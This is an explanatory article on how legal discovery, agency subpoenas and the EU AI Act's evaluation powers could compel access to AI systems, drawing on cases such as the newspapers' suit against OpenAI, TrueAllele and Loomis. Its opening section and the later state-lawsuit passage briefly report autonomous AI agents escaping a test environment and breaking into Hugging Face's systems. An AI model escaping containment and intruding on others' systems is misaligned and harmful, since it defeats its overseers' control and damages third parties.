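# Legal Discovery as a Template for Compelled Access to AI Systems

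## What legal discovery is, and what it means to question an AI system

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit, between the complaint and the trial, in which each side can make the other hand over documents, answer questions and open its property to inspection. Federal courts follow a single set of national rules, which took effect in September 1938. The rules are meant to secure a "just, speedy, and inexpensive" outcome, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. State courts have their own rules, many of which closely copy the federal ones.

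Courts and regulators could try to use the same methods on companies that build AI systems. Outsiders already examine some of these systems, but mostly on terms the developer sets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to sending the model queries. These terms can be very narrow. In 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Discovery is an appealing model mainly because a litigant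 offered terms like these can ask a judge for better ones.

### How discovery works

Opponents are forced to share evidence because each side holds facts the other needs, and a party has no reason to volunteer facts that damage its case. Before 1938, a party in federal court often learned what the other side had only when the trial began. The federal rules that took effect that year let parties learn it earlier, and in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) the Supreme Court treated mutual knowledge of the relevant facts as essential to proper litigation. Parties who know the same facts can also settle, or at least limit the trial to what they disagree about.

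Because discovery is expensive and intrusive, Rule 26(b)(1) limits it to material that is relevant, not privileged (privilege chiefly covers confidential communication with lawyers) and proportional, meaning that the needs of the case justify the burden of producing it. The National Law Review reports that courts apply this standard to data from generative AI as they would to any other electronic record.

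Most civil-law countries, a group that includes nearly all of continental Europe and Latin America, have nothing so broad. Judges there generally direct evidence gathering, and a party who wants an opponent's document usually has to identify it fairly precisely instead of asking for everything on a subject. The 1970 Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence across borders, lets member countries refuse requests for pretrial discovery of documents, and many have taken that option.

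American lawyers have five main discovery tools. Below, the requesting party is whoever wants the evidence, and the producing party is whoever holds it.

- Interrogatories (Rule 33) are written questions that the other party must answer in writing and under oath. The default limit is 25.
- Requests for production and inspection (Rule 34) reach documents, electronic data, physical objects and land. The official form, U.S. Courts' *Request to Produce Documents and Tangible Things*, covers permission to inspect and copy material and also "to test or sample" it, with a space for the time, place and manner.
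- In a deposition (Rule 30) a witness answers a lawyer's questions aloud and under oath, normally for no more than one seven-hour day. Rule 30(b)(6) extends this to companies. The company names a corporate representative, whom it has to prepare, and that person's answers bind it.
- Requests for admission (Rule 36) are statements that the other party must admit or deny. Silence for 30 days counts as an admission.
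- Subpoenas (Rule 45) reach people and companies outside the lawsuit. They matter a good deal for AI, because the employer or insurer that a plaintiff sues has often bought its system from somebody else. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that a developer in this position enjoys stronger protection against compelled access than a party would.

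Lawyers run most of discovery themselves, and a judge gets involved only when they disagree. The copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft has gone through nearly every stage of a discovery dispute.

Discovery starts with a request and a response. The newspapers asked OpenAI about its use of their articles in training. According to their own court filing, available through Law360, OpenAI replied each time that it would let the newspapers inspect the training data themselves, under a protocol still to be negotiated. The two sides agreed on a protocol in October 2024, after months of negotiation. *28 USC Appendix Rule 37*, as published by OpenJurist, requires a party to certify that it conferred with the other side in good faith, or tried to, before it asks the court to step in.

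The next stage is a motion to compel, which asks the court to order a party to answer or produce what it has refused. The version of Rule 37 that Counsel Stack carries allows one when a witness will not answer, a company fails to name a representative, an interrogatory goes unanswered, or a party does not permit an inspection. The newspapers filed one to obtain ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of what users asked and what the system replied. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). She found that OpenAI had not explained what risk remained for users, given that a protective order already limited who could see the logs and what they could do with them. OpenAI challenged the order before the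 district judge and lost on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The dispute over this one category of evidence had lasted about six months, since the plaintiffs filed their motion in July 2025.

Sanctions are the last step. The party that loses a motion to compel normally pays the other side's expenses for the motion, unless the losing position was substantially justified. The chart in *Discovery Remedies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, also lists heavier sanctions for a party that withholds what it had to disclose, including barring it from using the evidence and telling the jury about the failure. In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it was hiding important evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes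 AI copyright fight*, Associated Press).

### Four ways to question an AI system

"Questioning" has a fairly clear meaning for a human witness, but for an AI system it can refer to at least four activities: testing the system, reading its past outputs, looking inside it, and questioning the people who built it. Rule 34 covers the first three, while the fourth calls for the tools made for witnesses and parties.

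An examiner, meaning the outside person or body that questions or tests an AI system, can send the system inputs and record its outputs. Although a chatbot replies in sentences, this seems to fit the "test or sample" language of Rule 34 better than the rules for depositions or interrogatories. Those tools apply to parties and witnesses, who swear an oath and risk punishment for lying, and a model can do neither. Under Rule 34, a model would have roughly the same role as a brake assembly in a car-accident case. Its replies would be test results, and a human expert would have to explain what they are evidence of.

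Anyone can question a public chatbot without a court order, and the *New York Times* did. Its complaint showed OpenAI's models reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of service. The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's models* covers the exchange. Testing under conditions both sides had agreed to would remove the objection about terms of service, though they might still dispute what the outputs prove. Private testing of a public product is also limited because, as Cen and colleagues note, a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the problem.

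The second activity is reading records of what the system has already said. This is ordinary document production under Rule 34, and the 20 million ChatGPT logs are the best-known example. Logs show what happened to real users, including users of versions that no longer exist, but they contain only what those users happened to ask. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the 20 million are at most 0.2 percent of the total. Courts have started to address how to sample such records. Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* discusses an August 2026 order from a federal court in California that set a statistical protocol for drawing private subscribers' prompts and outputs.

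Third, the examiner can inspect the system's source code, training data, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). Rule 34 also covers this, but as inspection, usually on the producing party's own equipment. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that in a separate copyright case against OpenAI in San Francisco, the parties agreed that the training data would be inspected in a secure room, on a computer cut off from the internet. Systems that look things up as they answer also have retrieval data to inspect. ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence. Now What?* explains that in Encyclopaedia Britannica's suit against the AI search company Perplexity, the court ordered one more snapshot of the company's retrieval data.

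The newspapers' inspection of OpenAI's training data went badly. Cen and colleagues describe how OpenAI supplied two virtual machines on which the plaintiffs' lawyers could search for their clients' articles. After the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on the search, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the plaintiffs' handling of the machine. The newspapers then switched tools and served requests for admission, nearly 500 million of them by OpenAI's count, which OpenAI called unreasonable. The dispute seems to have ended with OpenAI doing more of the searching itself, using web addresses and six-word sequences that the newspapers supply. The formal right to inspect therefore mattered much less than who had to do the work and on whose machines.

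Finally, the examiner can question the people who built the system, using depositions, interrogatories and requests for admission without adaptation. In one of the suits against OpenAI, a magistrate judge allowed up to 20 hours of corporate-representative testimony and capped depositions of top executives at three and a half hours each (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Mag Judge Illson denial of plaintiffs discovery motions*, 2025). People can explain why they did something, which a model's outputs cannot show. Cen and Alur similarly argue in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing* that access to a trained model lets an auditor probe the finished product directly but reveals nothing about intention or process. Where a legal claim depends on what a company knew, questioning the right engineer may be more useful than prompting the model, even at great length.

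### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

AI researchers classify access by how far into the system the examiner can reach. The standard definitions come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them for AI.

Black-box access only lets someone send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access for everything that surrounds the model: documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Lawyers will find this category the most familiar,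 since much of it consists of documents.

In a variant that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the examiner can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. Rule 34 practice has a near equivalent in which parties agree to inspection without copying, as they often do for source code.

Sources define these labels differently. For Casper and colleagues, white-box access includes fine-tuning the model (training it further to see what changes). *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning outside the box, along with access to "helpful-only" models, which are versions trained without the usual refusals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts querying a helpful-only model as black-box access. It also treats information about the model, and the time allowed for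 the work, as separate from access to the model itself. An order that granted "white-box access" without defining it would invite a second dispute about what the phrase covers. Anyone drafting an access mandate (a law, rule or order that obliges a developer to let an examiner in) would do better to list the items it covers.

How much access an examiner needs depends on the question. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, suggests in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination. Commenters told the agency, however, that assessing malicious use of advanced models may require far more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because it yields evidence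 about the specific system at issue and partly because queries are easy to repeat.

Access alone may also be useless. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack. Four are the model, the data, the documentation and the logs, all of which a court can order a company to produce or open to inspection. The other three are expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. In ordinary discovery, courts mostly take these for granted because they assume that a party who receives a box of documents can read them. But the weights of a large model are of little use to a party with no hardware to run it on.

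The rules were also written for evidence that stays the same. The text of a contract does not change, and a lawyer can use the transcript to confront a witness who changes her story. A model can give two different answers to the same prompt, its developer can alter it overnight, and it is not bound by an oath. Rule 34's provision for testing physical objects comes closest to covering models, but its drafters did not have in mind an object that produces fluent explanations of its own behavior. It is therefore unclear how far procedures built for documents and human witnesses can serve someone examining a model.

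## How a court comes to order access

To get access to a developer's systems through a federal lawsuit, a plaintiff needs a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss, and must then request something relevant to that complaint. If the developer refuses, the plaintiff needs a judge to grant a motion to compel. The developer can object at every step, and it nearly always knows more about the system than the plaintiff does.

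### From complaint to order

Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a complaint has to allege facts that make the claim plausible. A plaintiff who offers only conclusions gets no discovery. This is a problem for people who suspect that software treated them unfairly, because the company has most of the facts about why it did so.

Some plaintiffs have made their claims plausible with facts they could collect from outside the company. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants, after more than a hundred rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Cen and colleagues report that in July 2024 the judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made discriminatory automated screening plausible. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners relied on a survey of about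 800 of the insurer's customers, in which Black claimants were 39 percent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork, and that was also enough. But few plaintiffs can commission a survey, and Mobley was fairly lucky that the timing of a rejection suggested automation.

A court can also dismiss a case at this stage based on a legal theory about what the system does. After a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her, a trial court dismissed her mother's suit, reasoning that TikTok was merely publishing other people's videos. An appeals court reversed in August 2024, treating the recommendations as TikTok's own speech. Neither court had independent evidence of how the model chose videos for her.

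The material must also be relevant, meaning that it bears on a claim or defense. Companies often contest relevance by playing down the system's role. State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but says its employees decide each claim. Patients accuse UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict to cut off care, but the company describes it as a guide for physicians. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the Canadian government described its visa-processing software as a way of displaying information. The court accepted this and ordered no production, so the applicants never saw the records that might have shown whether the description was accurate.

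Scheduling can have much the same effect as a ruling on relevance. In *Huskey*, a magistrate judge told the plaintiffs to identify the tools first and ask later how they worked. State Farm's lawyers then objected when its witnesses were asked basic questions about what the tools were for. The company later tried to use the thin record that resulted to move straight to the decision on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The judge refused in June 2025. UnitedHealth also asked to split discovery into stages, and the judge in that case refused too.

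A motion to compel often succeeds only in part. The patients suing UnitedHealth won documents about how the company developed and used nH Predict, but the court denied them its source code, data, rules and medical guidelines.

### The circular trap

Cen and colleagues reviewed lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and sorted the objections to access into two groups. In the first, the producing party argues that access is unnecessary because a general description of the method is enough, existing studies already show the system works, or a human made the decision. The second group concerns the harm or burden that access would impose on the producing party or its users. Meta said it withheld the mix of data behind its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons", OpenAI invoked its users' privacy, and several companies have argued that production would be too expensive or technically difficult.

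Together, these objections are circular. To show that access is necessary, the requesting party must identify a specific probable flaw in the system, which usually requires access. Until it shows that need, the court has little to weigh against the developer's concerns about secrecy or cost. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company holds the evidence and can also demand a justification that depends on it. They propose a three-part test to help judges avoid this problem, partly by letting one type of access substitute for another.

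In the Workday case, Mobley's lawyers asked for the data the company had used to check its screening tool for bias. Workday answered that no evaluation data existed because the tool was an algorithm, not a model. The lawyers pointed to a fact sheet in which Workday said it had tested the tool statistically for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. A developer that expects courts to accept such an answer has a reason not to test for bias, or at least not to keep the results.

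Some plaintiffs do escape the trap. Mobley, the *Huskey* plaintiffs, and the newspapers that prompted ChatGPT into reproducing their articles all got into discovery with outside evidence. Courts also have a good reason to demand some showing of need, because without one a competitor could sue mainly to see a rival's code. Cen and colleagues chose many of their cases from news coverage, a casebook and their own knowledge, so the collection is better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is. For one program, though, they counted every dispute they could find.

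### TrueAllele: 21 refusals in 24 disputes

TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, analyzes DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary methods. It produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations: that the suspect contributed to the sample, or that an unrelated person did. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code so they could challenge the result before a judge admitted it as evidence.

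Cen and colleagues found 24 cases with an active dispute over the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference. Courts that apply the *Frye* standard, which asks whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts a method, refused in 12 of 13 cases. State courts that apply *Daubert*, which has the judge consider factors such as testing and error rates, refused in all three cases. In the only federal case, the court ordered disclosure.

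These were criminal prosecutions, so the civil discovery rules did not apply directly. But a defendant facing prison has constitutional rights to a fair trial that a civil plaintiff lacks. If courts were still this reluctant, they probably would not be very sympathetic to a company's commercial opponent.

#### Chubbs: access refused

The best-known refusal is the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory matched him to a DNA profile that it expected in about one in 10,000 African Americans. TrueAllele then calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyer wanted the source code to find out how the second number could be so much larger, and argued that DNA was the only evidence against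 Chubbs.

Cybergenetics refused to hand over the code. It offered to demonstrate the program and run some more tests on data from the defense, but would not supply a working copy, which it said cost $60,000. The trial judge ordered disclosure under a protective order. When the prosecution still would not produce the code, he excluded the TrueAllele results.

The appeals court overturned the disclosure order. California lets the owner of a trade secret keep it private unless that would conceal fraud or "work injustice". In civil cases, a party seeking the secret must make a particularized showing that it is relevant and necessary. According to Cen and colleagues, the court thought Chubbs had not shown need, because his own expert seemed to understand the method and could read the patents and published articles. The court also relied on validation studies, which check a program's results on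 test samples. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* objects that studies of this kind of software are done almost entirely in-house.

Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, according to slides by Cybergenetics (2022), so no jury considered the number. The same slides compare nine programs and methods on his data. All nine favor the prosecution's explanation, but their likelihood ratios range from about 10,000 to more than a quintillion. The company could fairly stress that all nine favor the same side, but a defense lawyer could just as fairly argue that a description of the general approach does not explain a gap of 14 orders of magnitude, and that the explanation must lie in how each program implements it.

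#### Pickett: access granted

The New Jersey Appellate Division took the second view in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a Jersey City murder case had used TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the software's code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, and the court said they could have it under a protective order.

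In Pickett's case, the court still required a particularized need, but one much easier to show than in *Chubbs*. Under its test, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. Pickett had a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, explaining what the defense needed and why. He also had the history of another program to support his request.

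That program was the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner had developed for the same kind of analysis and used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to produce the source code. Adams examined it and found that the program sometimes dropped locations on the DNA from its calculation when a certain sum of frequencies exceeded 0.97. The program did not notify the user when it did this, and neither the publications about FST nor its validation materials mentioned it. According to the court, this caused FST to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office later phased FST out.

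FST undermined the main argument in *Chubbs*, because someone who had read everything published about the program would have understood the method and still missed the error. It also gave Pickett a specific reason for suspicion, which a requesting party normally can't find without already having access. Pickett had that reason only because an earlier defendant had won access and the findings had become public. An AI examination whose results stay sealed would not help the next litigant.

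The prosecution also argued that 36 validation studies already showed TrueAllele to be reliable. The court found that Cybergenetics, law enforcement laboratories, or both had carried out every one. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and was acknowledged for his guidance in the seventh. Developers have to test their own products, but here the prosecution was using the company's evidence about itself as a reason not to let anyone else check. According to a brief in the case, the version used on Pickett's samples was also newer than every study.

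The court was also unpersuaded by the 18 earlier courts that had denied independent review. Many of them relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that had accepted Perlin's view that validation studies were the best test. At the time, there were only two such studies, and he had helped write both. The court called this line of authority a "house of cards". The 21 refusals therefore should not be read as separate judgments about whether the code mattered.

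*Pickett* has weak points too. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competing program, but conceded that testing had revealed them before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case misdescribed its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. The argument therefore depends mostly on FST, and the court acknowledged that an error in one program does not prove an error in another.

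Cybergenetics argues more generally that the way to establish software's reliability is to run it on data, not to read its code. The New Jersey court answered that a breathalyzer reading can be checked against a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. For AI systems, the company's argument partly favors the requesting party, because if testing is what counts, a developer can hardly refuse to allow independent tests. Courts do not always grant even the access needed for testing. In 2018 a California appeals court overturned an order to produce both the STRmix program and its code, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*.

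### Loomis: when outputs were enough

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Eric Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to know how the program weighted its factors and which population it compared him with, information the developer treated as a trade secret.

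Loomis lost 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Cen and colleagues explain that the court ruled against him because he could see his scores, check the information about him that went into them, and read the developer's public guide, and because studies from other states suggested that the program was reasonably accurate. But the court required future sentencing reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

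The warning is hard to reconcile with the result. Loomis could correct a wrong entry in his criminal record, but he could not tell from his own inputs and score whether the program overestimates the risk posed by people like him. To find out, he would need many people's scores, or the ability to change one input at a time and see how the score changes. A study of New York offenders does not settle the question for Wisconsin either.

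Other courts have been more demanding in similar due process cases. In Idaho, a judge ordered nearly full disclosure of a fairly simple tool that set care budgets for disabled people. In Houston, teachers challenged secret performance scores that the school district used in firing decisions. Their expert saw part of the code but still could not reproduce a score, because each one depended on data about every other teacher. The judge left the trade secrets protected, but said in 2017 that the remedy for using secret algorithms without minimum due process was to overturn the policy. A court can therefore act without ordering access. But due process binds governments, so this remedy is little help against a private employer or insurer.

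### When the developer is not a party

The Houston scores came from a system the district licensed from the software company SAS. When the teachers asked for the code, the district replied that it did not have it, and SAS would not show the code to the district. Rule 34 covers only what a party has in its "possession, custody, or control", so buying a system instead of building one can put much of the evidence out of reach.

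That leaves a subpoena, which is a weaker tool. The court must protect a nonparty from significant expense, and it may cancel a subpoena for trade secrets unless the requesting party shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship. This brings back the circular trap in a stricter form. A nonparty also has no case to lose, so a judge cannot punish it by letting the jury assume that the withheld evidence was unfavorable to it, and must rely mainly on contempt. A subpoena to someone in another state takes more work. Chubbs's lawyer needed a certificate from a California court and then an order from a Pennsylvania one before Perlin had to appear.

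In the Workday case, the plaintiffs have been unable to get records of who applied, what scores they received and who advanced. Workday stores these records on its servers but says they belong to the employers, and the employers have told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

Courts do sometimes order nonparties to produce records. Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to accuse people of fraud, and a state audit of more than 22,000 of the system's findings concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. Some of the accused sued the contractors that built MiDAS. After eight months of noncompliance by the agency, which was not a defendant, the court ordered it to produce database files and emails. Where the law allows it, suing the developer directly, as Mobley and the Michigan plaintiffs did, avoids part of the problem. A buyer could also negotiate a contractual right to the developer's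 records, and many courts would treat that right as control over them.

### The European civil route

European claimants mostly lack broad discovery, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives a limited version of it to people harmed by a defective product. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer, so the developer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not careless.

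Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It must also consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could matter a lot for AI. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants in a similar way.

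Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble adds that in an AI case the claimant does not have to explain which features of the system make proof difficult.

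This weakens the circular trap but doesn't remove it, because the claimant still needs outside facts to make the claim plausible, much as under *Twombly*, and a strict national court could set that threshold high. Once the claimant meets it, withholding evidence becomes risky for the developer, because doing so can establish the defect the claimant was trying to prove.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Neither a newspaper with a copyright claim nor a rejected job applicant could use it. It applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Claimants will rely on those national laws, because a directive does not directly bind private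 companies. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures that each state has reported.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including some discrimination claims, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Someone considering a lawsuit could have sought that evidence before filing, and a claimant who had tried and failed to get it from the defendant could have sought it from another company that held it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement on it, and formally withdrew it later that year.

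## How a regulator can order access

A private plaintiff has to sue before demanding evidence, but a government agency can demand it before deciding whether anyone broke the law. The agency therefore avoids much of the circular problem of having to describe a probable flaw in a system before seeing it. It must still stay within the powers its legislature gave it. American agencies mostly rely on powers written long before AI, while the European Union has written new ones for AI models.

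### American agencies

The leading American case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had ordered salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier ruling against them. The companies objected that this was a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Under this ruling, a demand is generally valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

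Relevance here means relevance to the investigation, and the agency defines the investigation, so companies rarely win on that ground. Objections about cost rarely succeed either. A federal appeals court held in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that a demand is too burdensome only if it threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the normal operations of the business. A large AI developer would struggle to show that for almost any document request.

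Agencies make these demands in two main forms. An administrative subpoena is much like a court's subpoena, ordering someone to hand over documents or testify, but the agency issues it. A civil investigative demand can also require written answers to questions, so it combines several discovery tools in one document. The FTC has to say in the demand what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct might violate, but it does not have to show that a violation occurred. In July 2023 the press obtained a 20-page demand in which the FTC asked OpenAI how it trained and tested its models and what it did when they generated false statements about real people.

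Under either form, a company that refuses faces no penalty until the agency persuades a federal court to order compliance, and the company can raise its objections there. A determined company can therefore still delay access, though usually for less time than in a private suit.

It is less clear whether these demands would let an agency examine a model properly. The FTC's statute covers tangible things and documents, including logs and electronic files. Unlike Rule 34, it does not expressly mention testing. The agency could probably demand a copy of a model's weights, but it would then need the hardware and staff to run them. To run tests on the company's own servers, it would probably need the company's agreement or a court order in a later lawsuit.

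The FTC can also study an industry without investigating anyone in particular. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business and practices. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they make money from user engagement, and how they process what users type.

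These orders help a regulator compare companies, since they all answer the same questions, but each company is describing its own system. The orders can also be slow. The FTC sent 6(b) orders about AI partnerships to five companies in January 2024 and published the staff report a year later. The agency is not allowed to publish trade secrets, so outsiders typically see only a summary. A separate law requires an agency to get White House approval before sending identical questions to ten or more companies, which helps explain why these studies tend to be small.

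### State attorneys general and the new state laws

State attorneys general have similar investigative powers. In August 2025, Texas sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that the state said children could mistake for mental health services. An attorney general can also sue, and then gets the same discovery tools as any other plaintiff. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that month, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

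If that case proceeds in a California court, the state can ask to inspect, test or sample OpenAI's electronic data starting ten days after it serves the lawsuit. The state could also question OpenAI's staff under oath about what they knew, so discovery could go much further than the six-day outside investigation did. But by suing, the state accepts the limits that apply to other litigants, and OpenAI can demand documents from it.

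Two state laws aimed at the most advanced AI developers provide less access than their reputation might suggest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The release report must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer does not have to involve any. The public can read what developers publish, but can't demand the underlying tests, query the model, or obtain the incident reports under California's public records law.

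New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow SB 53 closely. Its duties apply from January 1, 2027. The act allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it doesn't give outside examiners a right to test models either. An early draft would have required annual third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

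Both laws do make a later demand easier to justify. A published safety framework contains statements that an attorney general can check, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also lets developers redact trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. An attorney general who suspects that a company did not follow its framework can therefore ask for a specific document. The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

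### Europe: from questions to model access

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models usable for many tasks. It places extra duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm such as major cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers and gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

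#### Requests for information

The lightest of these powers is a written request. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask providers for the documentation the Act requires them to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

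This works somewhat like interrogatories, but without the 25-question limit or a judge. Nobody answers under oath, so the fines have to deter false answers instead. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they say.

#### Evaluations

The AI Office can go further and evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. It also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

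The first ground avoids the circular problem because the Commission has to prove only that the provider's answers left the question open, not that the model has a flaw. A vague reply, which may help a defendant in an American court, gives the Commission a reason to ask for access to the model. The systemic-risk ground does not require an earlier request.

For either kind of evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API (the interface that programs use to query a model) or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

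#### What an access decision contains

Article 92 leaves the details to a separate act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and a time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). Without these minimums, a provider could offer a connection too slow to complete an evaluation that needs a million queries.

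The regulation then lists what access can include:

- access through an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it

Access can also include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and that is not a maximum under the regulation. This clause may matter more than the list because it lets the Commission request fine-tuning access and helpful-only models, which are not named, if the provider's staff can use them. It also covers any new tool a developer builds for its own researchers. The Commission still has to show that the access is appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so it can't demand the weights for every question.

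Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This requirement would presumably cover a rate limit, a filter that blocks dangerous test prompts, or a contract term that forbids certain tests. The meanings of "materially" and "appropriate" are open to dispute, and no court has interpreted them yet.

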